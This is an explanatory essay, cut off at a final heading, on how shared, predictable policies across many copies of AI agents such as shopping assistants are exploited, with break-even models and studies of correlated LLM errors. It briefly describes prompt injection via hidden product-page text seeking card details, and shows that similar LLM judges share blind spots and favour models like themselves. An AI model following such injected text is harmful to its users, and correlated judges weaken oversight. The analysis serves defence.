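# How shared, predictable AI policies are exploited, and whether diversity or randomness helps

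## What does it mean for deployed AI systems to share a policy, and who exploits it?

A company that sells an AI system usually sells the same system to everyone, so thousands or millions of people run it at once. Because every copy uses the same model and instructions, the copies respond to the same situation in much the same way, and anyone who learns how one behaves learns a good deal about the rest. Sellers, rivals, traders and criminals can use that knowledge at the expense of the people who rely on the system.

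An AI buying assistant might have a million users. When one of them asks for a kettle, the assistant searches the shops, compares the offers and pays. It is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as buying, trading or running code, as well as answering questions. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from text to predict and produce text. Such wide use is still hypothetical. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion.

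### The basic terms

The assistant's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. The word comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by reward. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains that a policy in this field describes what to do in every state. An engineer may write the policy out ("take the cheapest offer with at least four stars"), or training may encode it in billions of numbers that nobody can read. In both cases, the policy covers offers the assistant has never seen, and an outsider can learn how the assistant responds to such offers by making them and watching.

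Each user's running instance of the assistant is a *copy*. A *variant* is a version that behaves differently from other versions. For example, the vendor might ship one variant that weighs delivery time heavily and another that gives it little weight. A *monoculture* is a population in which many deployed systems follow the same policy or very similar ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defines the term more strictly, as a single algorithm making all decisions of a certain type. The looser definition suits deployed AI better because two products that differ in name and detail can still be exploited with the same trick.

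Copies that share a policy have the same odds of taking each action, but they may not act identically. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) points out that an LLM samples its output at random, so an agent may act differently under identical conditions. Two copies that compare the same ten kettles, for example, may buy different ones. But if each copy has an 80% chance of picking the first kettle listed, a seller who gets first place can expect about 80% of the orders without knowing which users will place them.

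An *exploit* is an input or strategy that makes a policy act against the interest of the person it serves. Suppose a shopping assistant compares shelf prices and ignores return fees. A shop that discovers this can cut a kettle's price by a dollar and charge fifteen dollars for returns. The assistant will then prefer that shop for every user who wants that kettle, including those likely to return it.

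The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose the whole harvest to one pest. Writers on computer security borrowed it for networks of machines with identical software, most prominently in a 2003 report by Dan Geer and colleagues. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied it to algorithms that make decisions, such as whom to hire. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) describes a "vulnerability monoculture" among AI models, in which the danger comes from a weakness that all the models share, however strong each one is otherwise. Hedden and Raghavan warn against settling the matter by a quick analogy with agriculture. The analogy also omits one way to exploit a shared policy, since a shop can experiment on one copy of an assistant to prepare for the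 others, which a blight cannot do with plants.

### Where the sameness comes from

The most obvious reason AI systems share a policy is that they run on the same model. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, because only well-resourced firms can afford to build leading models. Five shopping assistants with different brand names, for example, may all run on the same model.

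A vendor also gives every copy the same standing instructions, search tool and checkout procedure. Reid and colleagues describe a shared base model as the norm for agents inside a single organisation, because making agents differ takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardisation, such as easy maintenance and predictability. This reasoning seems to apply more strongly to a vendor with a million customers, which would have to test and support every variant.

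Models from different developers also resemble one another. Their training data overlap, since many developers draw on collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their designs and final training methods are similar. A newer source of similarity is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Qwen and Llama, two other companies' model families, and that versions of open models from five developers have been trained on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. A user who switches to another developer's model may therefore remain in the same monoculture.

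Assistants that run on different models can still share a weakness if they rely on the same source of information. If most assistants take their prices and reviews from one comparison site, a forged review on that site reaches all of them, even if their policies have little else in common. Replacing an assistant's model doesn't fix this, because the new model would get the same forged review.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work on the "Rashomon effect", the finding that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A vendor could therefore, in principle, ship several variants without losing accuracy. The obstacle is mostly cost.

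### Accident, herding and exploitation

Discussions of monoculture often run together three kinds of trouble that have different causes and call for different remedies.

A shared failure can be accidental, as when a shopping assistant misreads the price per 100 grams as the price per pack and a million users overpay for coffee. Much of the research on algorithmic monoculture concerns failures of this kind, particularly the tendency of systems with common components to turn down the same people for jobs or loans. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a monoculture shuts out more people overall. In their example, two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates. A given candidate ends up jobless under two of the six possible rankings if the firms share one, and under 12 of the 36 possible pairs if each firm has its own, so the chance is one in three either way. That result depends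 on a fixed number of jobs. The number of shoppers who can overpay isn't fixed, so a mistake that every copy of an assistant makes can hurt every user.

Herding can happen even when no assistant makes a mistake. A kettle drops to $20, a large share of the million assistants order it within the same minute, and the shop runs out. Each copy made a sensible choice for its own user, but too many made it at once, so a more accurate assistant would not help. Hedden and Raghavan mention a similar problem in hiring, where firms that rank candidates alike may pursue the same few people and fail to fill their posts.

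Exploitation requires a person or firm to study the policy and act on what they learn, as the shop with the return fee did. It often starts from one of the other two. Reid and colleagues give the invented example of a fraud-detection system with five agents, all fine-tuned from the same base model. Fraudsters come up with a scheme whose wording the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents let it through, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The fraudsters have exploited a blind spot that training created by accident. Similarly, a dealer who expects the assistants to herd can buy up the kettles an hour earlier.

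The distinction matters most for testing. A developer can estimate the rate of accidental failure by running the assistant on ordinary purchases. Suppose this shows a blind spot that turns up by accident in one of every 100,000 purchases and so costs very little. A seller who knows about it can trigger it in every purchase from them, and the test would not reveal that risk.

### Matching pennies

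Matching pennies, a simple game from game theory, shows how an exploiter uses knowledge of a policy. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. Even wins Odd's penny if the two match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ. The table lists Even's payoff first.

| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even plays heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even plays tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

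Suppose Odd plays heads with probability *q*, and Even knows *q*. Even expects to win *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 pennies per round by playing heads, and 1 − 2*q* by playing tails. Even's *best response*, the action with the highest expected payoff against a known policy, is heads if *q* is above one half and tails if it is below. Against this response, Odd loses a penny every round by always playing heads, and a fifth of a penny per round on average by playing heads 60% of the time. At *q* = ½, Odd's expected loss is zero whatever Even does. Playing heads with probability ½ is a *mixed strategy*, a policy that chooses its action at random with fixed probabilities.

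Odd could announce this policy beforehand without losing anything. That would be a *commitment*, which means fixing one's policy first and letting the other side see it before they act. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from tossing the coin first and committing to the result. If Even sees the result, Even wins every time. So Odd can publish the probabilities and needs to hide only the toss, and only until Even has moved. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to all two-player games with finitely many actions in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players choose their probabilities as well as possible, a player can guarantee herself as much when her opponent knows her probabilities as she could get if she knew his. Security planners have applied this idea in the "security games" that Schroeder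 de Witt (2025) describes in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. A defender commits to a randomised strategy, and the attacker chooses the best response to it. Los Angeles International Airport has used a system built on such a model.

The buying assistant is in Odd's position whenever a shop gains by guessing the assistant's next choice. A shop learns little about *q* from the handful of rounds it gets against one human shopper, but it can pool its rounds against copies of one policy. After 10,000 of these rounds, the standard error on its estimate of *q* is half a percentage point, about enough to detect a bias of 51 to 49.

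In most trade, unlike in matching pennies, buyer and seller can both gain. Being predictable can help when interests overlap in this way. Conitzer gives a game in which one player doubles her payoff, from 1 to 2, by committing in advance to an action she would otherwise never take.

### Adversaries and counterparties

The people who exploit AI systems fall into two groups. An adversary breaks rules, for example by forging reviews or by hiding text in a product page that instructs the assistant to hand over card details. A *counterparty*, such as a seller, rival or trader, deals with the system lawfully and may gain by predicting it, just as Even breaks no rule of the game by guessing well.

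Even some adversaries are hard to classify under the law. Lawmakers built the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US federal anti-hacking law, around unauthorised access to computers. Calo and colleagues applied it to a series of cases in which someone tricks a system without breaking into it, and found no clear answer. Three of them had earlier shown that someone who knows an image classifier, such as one a driverless car might use, can make it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They also found it hard to draw a line, because make-up that defeats facial recognition relies on similar technical principles and seems legitimate to most people.

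Exploitation by counterparties is even harder to outlaw, as financial markets show. In *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, Fletcher (2019) studied "open-market manipulation", in which traders distort prices through real trades, without lying or fraud. US regulators had argued that such trades are illegal if the trader intends to manipulate. In November 2018 a federal court in New York rejected that theory in a case against the trading firm DRW. The judge wrote, "It is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Court Again Rejects a CFTC Manipulation Claim*, 2018). The case did not involve AI, but a shop that has worked out how an AI assistant chooses could make the same defence.

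A ban on predicting the assistant would also prohibit conduct that everyone wants. If a shop notices that the assistant prefers long warranties and starts to offer one, it has predicted the policy and served the user. If it instead advertises a ten-year warranty and excludes nearly every fault in the small print, it has gamed the policy. Hedden and Raghavan define gaming as raising one's score on some measure without improving the underlying quality. They discuss a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which gaming a measure raises that one score a lot, while real improvement raises every score a little. Gaming is therefore most worthwhile when there is only one score to aim at. Hedden and Raghavan object that a job candidate who faces many different algorithms might still pick one firm and game its algorithm. This objection looks weaker for sellers, because a candidate needs only one job, while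 a shop wants as many sales as it can get, and gaming one assistant among many would win it only that assistant's customers.

Fletcher proposes judging trades by harm as well as intent. A court would ask whether the trader interfered with the market's ability to set an accurate price, or used trades to create conditions that improperly reduced other traders' chances. This test might cover someone who moves a price to trigger other people's algorithms. It would apply much less clearly to a shop that sets its own price, tells no lies, and correctly guesses how a million assistants will respond.

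## Why is a shared policy worth more to an attacker?

Finding an exploit costs about the same whether it works on one copy of an AI system or on a million, but the earnings grow with the number of copies. A shared policy can therefore justify developing an exploit that would never be profitable against a single user.

### The break-even point

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) calculate the value of an attack as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the exploit. If an exploit earns *g* from each of *N* copies and has a fixed cost of *C*, the attacker's profit is *Ng* − *C*.

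Suppose the buying assistant has a million users, and a shop can spend $50,000 to find an exploit that earns it $2 from each of them. The exploit would earn only $2 if it worked on one user, but $2 million if it worked on all of them, for a profit of $1.95 million. The shop would break even at 25,000 users. The same arithmetic applies to a counterparty that stays within the law. The $50,000 budget is not obviously too small. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a RAND study in which working exploits for ordinary software took a median of 22 days to develop, and $50,000 would pay for that time at almost $2,300 a day.

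Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack "scalable" if doubling the number of victims adds much less than double the cost. Most kinds of attack are not scalable, because they need some work on each victim. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of passwords based on a dog's name. Knowing the name may get an attacker into an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than they are worth. If a million assistants share one policy, an attacker doesn't have to study each of them, because what they learn about one applies to the rest.

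*Vulnerability Abundance* also offers a formula for exposure, which multiplies how common a type of flaw is, the software's market share, and the chance that someone exploits the flaw. The formula probably understates the effect of market share. Attackers who want money prefer large targets, so the chance of exploitation should rise with market share.

### Practice and targeting

Identical copies also make exploits easier to find. A dishonest shop can subscribe to the assistant like any other customer, test thousands of product pages on its own copy, and keep one that works. The eventual victims never see the failed attempts. A rival can likewise use a copy to test how the assistant would respond to a price before setting it. A vendor that hosts the assistant on its own servers might notice such an account, but it can't see tests that someone runs on a downloaded model.

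According to *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (Coffman and Gearhart, 2019), when copies of a program differ, an attacker can plant a variant whose weakness they already know, steal the target's variant to study it, or experiment on the live system with a much lower chance of success. All of these leave traces, such as crashes and odd log entries, that can reveal the attacker.

A shared policy also spares attackers the work of choosing victims. Herley shows how hard that choice can be. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs at least one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker needs an observable sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. In a monoculture, almost every user is a good target. An attacker who runs a shop doesn't have to look for them, because their assistants come to the shop's page.

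### How many variants would stop the attack?

Suppose the vendor splits its million users equally among *k* variants, and an exploit for one variant never works on another. Each exploit then earns *Ng*/*k* but still costs *C*. Attacking stays profitable until *k* reaches *Ng*/*C*, which is 40 in the illustration.

| Variants | Income per exploit | Cost of exploiting every variant | Attacker's profit | Users' loss |
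|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000,000 | $50,000 | $1,950,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 4 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $1,800,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 20 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 39 | $51,282 | $1,950,000 | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 41 | $48,780 | no attack | $0 | $0 |

With four variants, the attacker pays $150,000 more, but users still lose $2 million. Users lose the same amount with 39 variants, but with 41 they lose nothing. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) reaches a compatible result for computer networks. More diversity can improve security against an attacker of fixed ability, as long as there are always some vulnerabilities the attacker can't exploit.

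The sharp drop in the table depends on the attacker having unlimited time. At 22 days per exploit, one person would need more than 14 months to exploit 20 variants. If the attacker can manage only two exploits before the vendor changes the assistant, four variants cut the loss to $1 million. A few variants may therefore help against small operators but do little against well-funded ones.

The threshold of 40 also depends heavily on *g* and *C*. Herley argues that criminals find it much harder to turn access into money than most people suppose. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, for example, and hijacked computers sold for about $100 to $180 per thousand in one market. At the top price, 18 cents per victim, four variants would make the attack in the illustration unprofitable. A shop that exploits a buying assistant can make money more easily, though, because the assistant pays it directly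 through what looks like an ordinary sale.

The cost of finding exploits may be falling. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 flaws planted in software, at an average cost of about $152 per task (Ghanem, 2026, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*). Those tasks involved finding and repairing software flaws, which is different from working out how to fool a shopping assistant. But if *C* fell to $152 in the illustration, the vendor would need more than 13,000 variants.

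Carlini and colleagues make the same point about software with few users. An application with 10,000 users costs less to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so attackers have mostly left small applications alone. The paper argues that LLMs can change this by finding easy flaws in small applications cheaply. A vendor that splits its assistant into many variants relies on the same protection that small applications used to have. It may also make each variant easier to exploit if it has to divide the same testing budget among them.

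In 2008 Adam O'Donnell, a security researcher, calculated the market share at which Macs would become as attractive to criminals as Windows PCs. He assumed that antivirus software was 80% effective on PCs and that Mac users had none (Engadget, 2011). MacSurfer carried the equation, in which *f* is the market share of computers other than Macs and every victim has the same value *v*: (1 − 0.8)*fv* = (1 − *f*)*v*. This gives *f* = 5/6, so Macs should have been safe until they made up about a sixth of all computers. But in April 2012, when their share was about 11%, malware called Flashback infected around 700,000 of them, according to Rik Farrow's *Musings* column in *;login:* (2012).

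The equation compares the two platforms as though an attacker had to choose between them, and it leaves out the fixed cost. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* suggests that this cost mattered, since criminals could buy Windows malware ready-made but had to build their own tools for Macs. Once those tools existed, Macs' 11% share of the world's computers still offered a very large number of victims. One outbreak can't establish a general rule, but this one fits the break-even model, in which a minority variant is safe only if it has too few users to repay the attacker.

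### When exploits transfer

So far, we have assumed that each exploit works on only one variant. In practice, variants may share weaknesses, as *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* points out for software products from different makers. The *transfer rate*, *t*, is the chance that an exploit found on one variant also works on another.

An exploit then reaches all *N*/*k* users of the first variant and, on average, a fraction *t* of the users of the other *k* − 1. Its expected reach is

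(*N*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*t*).

This is the reach it would have if there were fewer variants that shared nothing. The *effective number of variants* is the number of fully independent variants that would give the same protection:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*t*).

The effective number of variants equals *k* when the transfer rate *t* is 0, and 1 when *t* is 1, as if the variants were identical. For values in between, it rises towards 1/*t* as the vendor adds variants, but never exceeds it. A transfer rate of 0.5 caps the effective number at 2, so a thousand variants protect users about as well as two independent ones.

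Even rare transfer greatly reduces the protection from extra variants. At *t* = 0.02, the effective number of variants cannot exceed 50, and the vendor needs 196 actual variants to reach the effective 40 that would stop the attack in the illustration. At *t* = 0.025 or above, no number of variants is enough.

The attacker can also build further exploits for users the first one missed. Suppose *t* = 0.5, there are thousands of variants, and each exploit transfers independently of the others. The first exploit would earn about $1 million, and each later one would earn about half of what is left. Five exploits would cost $250,000 and take about $1.94 million of the possible $2 million. A sixth would earn about $31,000, which is less than it would cost.

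Transfer can also lower the cost of the next exploit. Coffman and Gearhart expect the cost per target to stay constant at first, then fall as the attacker learns what the variants have in common, until the diversity scheme eventually stops helping. If the first exploit cost $50,000 and each later one $10,000, the attack would stay profitable until there were 196 variants, even without any direct transfer.

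The vendor therefore needs to know *t* to judge what its variants are worth. It can't find *t* by counting brand names, because products from different companies may share a model or training data.

### Average loss and the spread of losses

The break-even model assumes that attackers want money. Carlini and colleagues list some who don't, such as the curious author of an early internet worm, the vandals who renamed the US Department of Justice's website the "Department of Injustice" in 1996, and states that want to spy or disrupt. These attackers may act even if they would earn little or nothing.

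Suppose that each variant has a 10% chance of being successfully attacked each year, regardless of how many people use it. With one variant, the users have a 10% chance of losing $2 million, so their average loss is $200,000 a year. With four independent variants, each has a 10% chance of costing its users $500,000, so the average total loss is still $200,000 a year.

The standard deviation of the yearly loss falls from $600,000 to $300,000. The chance that everyone loses at once drops from 10% to 0.01%, while the chance that at least some users lose rises from 10% to about 34%. Each user's risk stays the same, but a vendor that has promised to refund its customers, or an insurer that covers them, may be able to survive four small losses in different years but not one large one.

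Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, prove a more general result for a firm that can install one software product everywhere or mix two. If the two products attract attacks at comparable rates, the mix has a less risky distribution of losses, one that any risk-averse firm would prefer. The more vulnerabilities the products share, the more strongly their failures are correlated. Their formulas also imply that, at equal attack rates, the mix has the same average number of failures per year as either product alone. If one product attracts far more attacks than the other, the firm may do better to install only the safer one.

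In their model, a firm's mix of products doesn't affect how often each product is attacked. This assumption is reasonable for one firm among many, since criminals won't abandon a popular program because a single company stopped using it. It is less reasonable for the vendor of a widely used assistant. Splitting that vendor's users among variants changes what each exploit is worth, and profit-seeking attackers may respond.

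### The same formula for independent opinions

The spread of losses depends on the effective number too. The average of *k* quantities that each have variance σ² and a correlation of φ with one another has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*.

That is the variance one would get from *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent quantities, which is the earlier formula with φ in place of *t*. The formula also applies to opinions. If five advisers tend to make the same mistakes, asking all five is only a little better than asking one or two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

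Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine LLMs from seven model families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not have raised that above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges that checked product data was worth about 2.6 independent votes.

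This matters for *layered diversity*, in which several variants check the same decision and an exploit has to work against all of them. That is much easier if the variants share blind spots, as the five fraud-detection agents do in Reid and colleagues' invented example.

The correlation φ is close to the transfer rate *t* when errors are rare, but not equal to it. If every variant errs with probability *p*, then φ = (*t* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time, so a correlation of 0.39 means that when one model erred, another erred on the same question about 59% of the time.

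Both numbers are averages, but an attacker can choose an exploit that works better than average. In Kohli's experiment, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. An attacker would need only one of those 51 to fool the whole panel. An attacker who can practise on several variants can discard the exploits that fail to transfer and keep those that work on all of them, so the average transfer rate understates the danger from a patient attacker.

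### The race between reuse and repair

A monoculture gives the defender one large advantage, because a single discovery can lead to a single fix that protects every copy. The value of an exploit therefore depends on how many copies it reaches before the vendor fixes the flaw.

Suppose the shop's exploit reaches 10,000 of the million users and earns $20,000 each day, so the shop needs two and a half days to recover its $50,000. If the vendor fixes the weakness after two days, the users lose $40,000 and the shop loses money. In the same illustration, four variants without detection left the users $2 million worse off. A faster exploit gives the vendor much less time to respond. The Code Red worm infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours through one flaw, according to Grantome's *Automated and Adaptive Diversity for Improving Computer System Security*. At that pace and $2 per victim,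 an attacker would recover $50,000 in under an hour.

Attackers have often been able to keep exploiting flaws in ordinary software after a fix exists, because users install fixes slowly. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite evidence that patching 90% of vulnerable systems may take more than six months. In their model, a new exploit has a large fixed cost, and the number of machines vulnerable to the old one shrinks gradually as patches spread, so the attacker should keep using the old exploit until it no longer earns enough.

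The team tested this on two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. It took around 800 days after a first attack for the next attack on a similar system to be as likely to use a new vulnerability as the old one. Earlier work they cite found that attackers used only about 100 of some 50,000 known vulnerabilities. The results for server software were less clear, and the data come from before 2014, when AI could not yet make new exploits cheaper. Still, the findings support the main assumption of the break-even model, that the fixed cost of an exploit holds attackers back.

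A vendor that hosts its AI assistant can patch every copy at once, so it is more likely to have trouble noticing an exploit than distributing a fix. Herley observes that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide, and that they alert both defenders and rival criminals. This is less true when each victim loses very little. Few people will notice or complain about a $2 overpayment, and a shared policy makes such small amounts worth taking.

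Using several variants of a policy can slow the defender down. Suppose one victim in 1,000 complains. If all users share one policy and the shop tricks 10,000 of them a day, the vendor receives ten complaints a day about the same trick. If the shop can exploit only one of four equally common variants, it tricks 2,500 users a day, and the vendor waits four times as long for the same number of complaints. The fix protects only a quarter of users unless the other three variants share the weakness, and the vendor still has to find any other weaknesses in those variants.

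## How alike are the AI models now in use?

Researchers have mostly measured how often different AI models give the same answers to ordinary test questions, which is easier than testing how often exploits transfer between models. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies use different measures and partly because researchers disagree about how much agreement to expect by chance.

### Three measures of similarity

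Suppose two shopping assistants make the same 1,000 purchases, each time choosing from four kettles, one of which is best for the user. The simplest measure of how alike they are is raw agreement, the share of purchases in which both pick the same kettle. Raw agreement rises with accuracy even if the assistants share no flaws, because there is only one right answer. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of purchases.

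| | Both 50% accurate, unrelated mistakes | Both 90% accurate, unrelated mistakes | Both 90% accurate, related mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 250 | 810 | 860 |
| Only one right | 500 | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong, same kettle | 83 | 3 | 40 |
| Both wrong, different kettles | 167 | 7 | 20 |
| **Raw agreement** | 33% | 81% | 90% |
| **Agreement when both are wrong** | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| **Chance-adjusted agreement** | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

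Agreement on wrong answers counts only the purchases that both assistants get wrong. If there are three wrong kettles to choose from, assistants that err at random would pick the same wrong one in a third of those cases, however accurate they are overall.

Chance-adjusted agreement keeps all the purchases but subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a version called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

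(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For two assistants that are each 90% accurate, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. If they actually agree on 90% of purchases, the score is (0.9 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. CAPA also uses the probability a model gives to each answer. If one model gives two kettles probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, CAPA treats the models as nearly alike, although their top choices differ.

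None of these numbers is the transfer rate. Suppose two assistants each get 100 purchases wrong, but only ten of those purchases are the same, and in six of the ten they pick the same bad product. They agree in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, but when one is wrong, the other is also wrong only 10% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of cases where at least one model is wrong. In this example, that is 6 out of 190, or about 3%.

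### What the large comparisons found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using two sets of results. The first came from HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford University, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The second came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions. Agreement there averaged 42%, compared with 13% for random picks, which would match less often because most questions had ten options.

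Other writers have mixed up the two results. For example, Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* applies the 60% figure to the full set of more than 350 models.

Some pairs of models were very similar despite their unrelated names. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A vendor that used them as separate variants would have gained almost no diversity.

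On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more often when they shared a developer, and about 8 points more often when they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and architectures.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen the trend. In one small comparison, Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, from different developers, had a CAPA of 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it. These models are now old. The trend suggests that their more accurate successors may be more alike, but neither study tested them.

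Similarity also weakens layered diversity, where one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for those models' accuracy.

The 33% baseline that Kim and colleagues used on HELM assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which is rarely true. Suppose one of three wrong kettles accounts for 80% of all mistakes and the other two for 10% each. Two assistants whose errors are otherwise unrelated would then pick the same wrong kettle in 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the cases where both are wrong, more than the 60% on HELM. A measure that assumes equally likely errors will count this agreement as similarity between the models, although it may come from the question.

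### Do models fail together because the questions are hard?

Models may also get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard for all of them, even if they share no particular flaw. Goel and colleagues doubted that difficulty explained their trend, since similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight rise on the hardest. Zinner (2026) studied 395 models and 27,842 questions in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* and reached a very different conclusion.

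Zinner concluded that most of the shared failure among the models tested was consistent with some questions being hard for all of them, even though the models' median CAPA was 0.498, which looks like strong similarity. Zinner fitted an item-response model, a method that exam designers use. It estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, then uses these estimates to predict how likely each model is to answer each question correctly. The differences between the predictions and the actual results had a median correlation of −0.018 across pairs of models, which is practically zero.

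Zinner also grouped the models by which questions they failed and checked whether the groups matched the models' developers. The match was 0.012 in the large set and −0.071 in a later test of ten models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce.

The study appeared in August 2026 on Future Shock, a website that tracks AI progress, with a "Beacon Bot" listed as co-author. Readers can't use its public data to rerun every analysis from the models' original answers. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions for Zinner to compare them. The headline figures of 0.498 and −0.018 can't be compared directly, because the first measures agreement beyond chance and the second measures the correlation between leftover errors.

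The later test gave all ten models the same 1,500 new questions, so no pairs were missing. After the adjustment for difficulty, models from different families still had a small positive dependence of 0.068 (uncertainty range 0.039 to 0.093).

A more basic problem is that the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own results. If all 395 models get a misleading question wrong, the method rates it as very difficult, and little shared error remains. This happens whether the question is truly hard or the models all learned the same mistake in training, so the leftover correlations tend to average close to zero.

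*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) demonstrated this problem some months before Zinner's study. It reanalysed the same two collections that Kim and colleagues, including Garg, had used to compare models. Accounting for question difficulty made the models look much less similar, and some correlations turned slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues then tested a set of models that included many they knew to be alike. They trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, 40 of them using a technique called random forest. When they estimated the difficulty of the questions from the random forests alone, these models seemed almost independent. The similarity between them became visible as the team added other kinds of model. The same thing happened with OpenAI's models on HELM. The team also proved that a sufficiently flexible account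 of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared failure. They conclude that a monoculture is hardest to measure when one exists.

Some similarity remained among the more varied Hugging Face models. They fell into two clusters that differences in subject knowledge did not explain. The clusters seemed to reflect the models' origins, including common contributors and development methods. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zinner's result, because a developer's name is a poor guide to a model's origins when many developers build on one another's models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. In that study, 15 small models gave rough numerical estimates, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or 0.69 after adjusting for the size of the true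 answer.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found strong similarity even after adjusting for task difficulty. It scored ten leading models on 62 tasks. Within one group of these models, the scores had an average correlation of 0.90, which fell only to 0.84 after controlling for each task's average score. With so few tasks and models, this is weak evidence about models in general, but it shows that difficulty doesn't always explain the similarity.

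The cause of a shared failure hardly matters to someone who wants to exploit these models. If a shop writes a warranty so confusing that every assistant misreads it, the warranty would be classed as a hard question in an item-response model, but the shop would still profit from every assistant. The cause matters more to an assistant's vendor, because a model with different training might avoid a mistake that the others all learned, but changing models won't help much if the warranty would confuse any reader.

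### Where "ten forecasters worth 1.4" comes from

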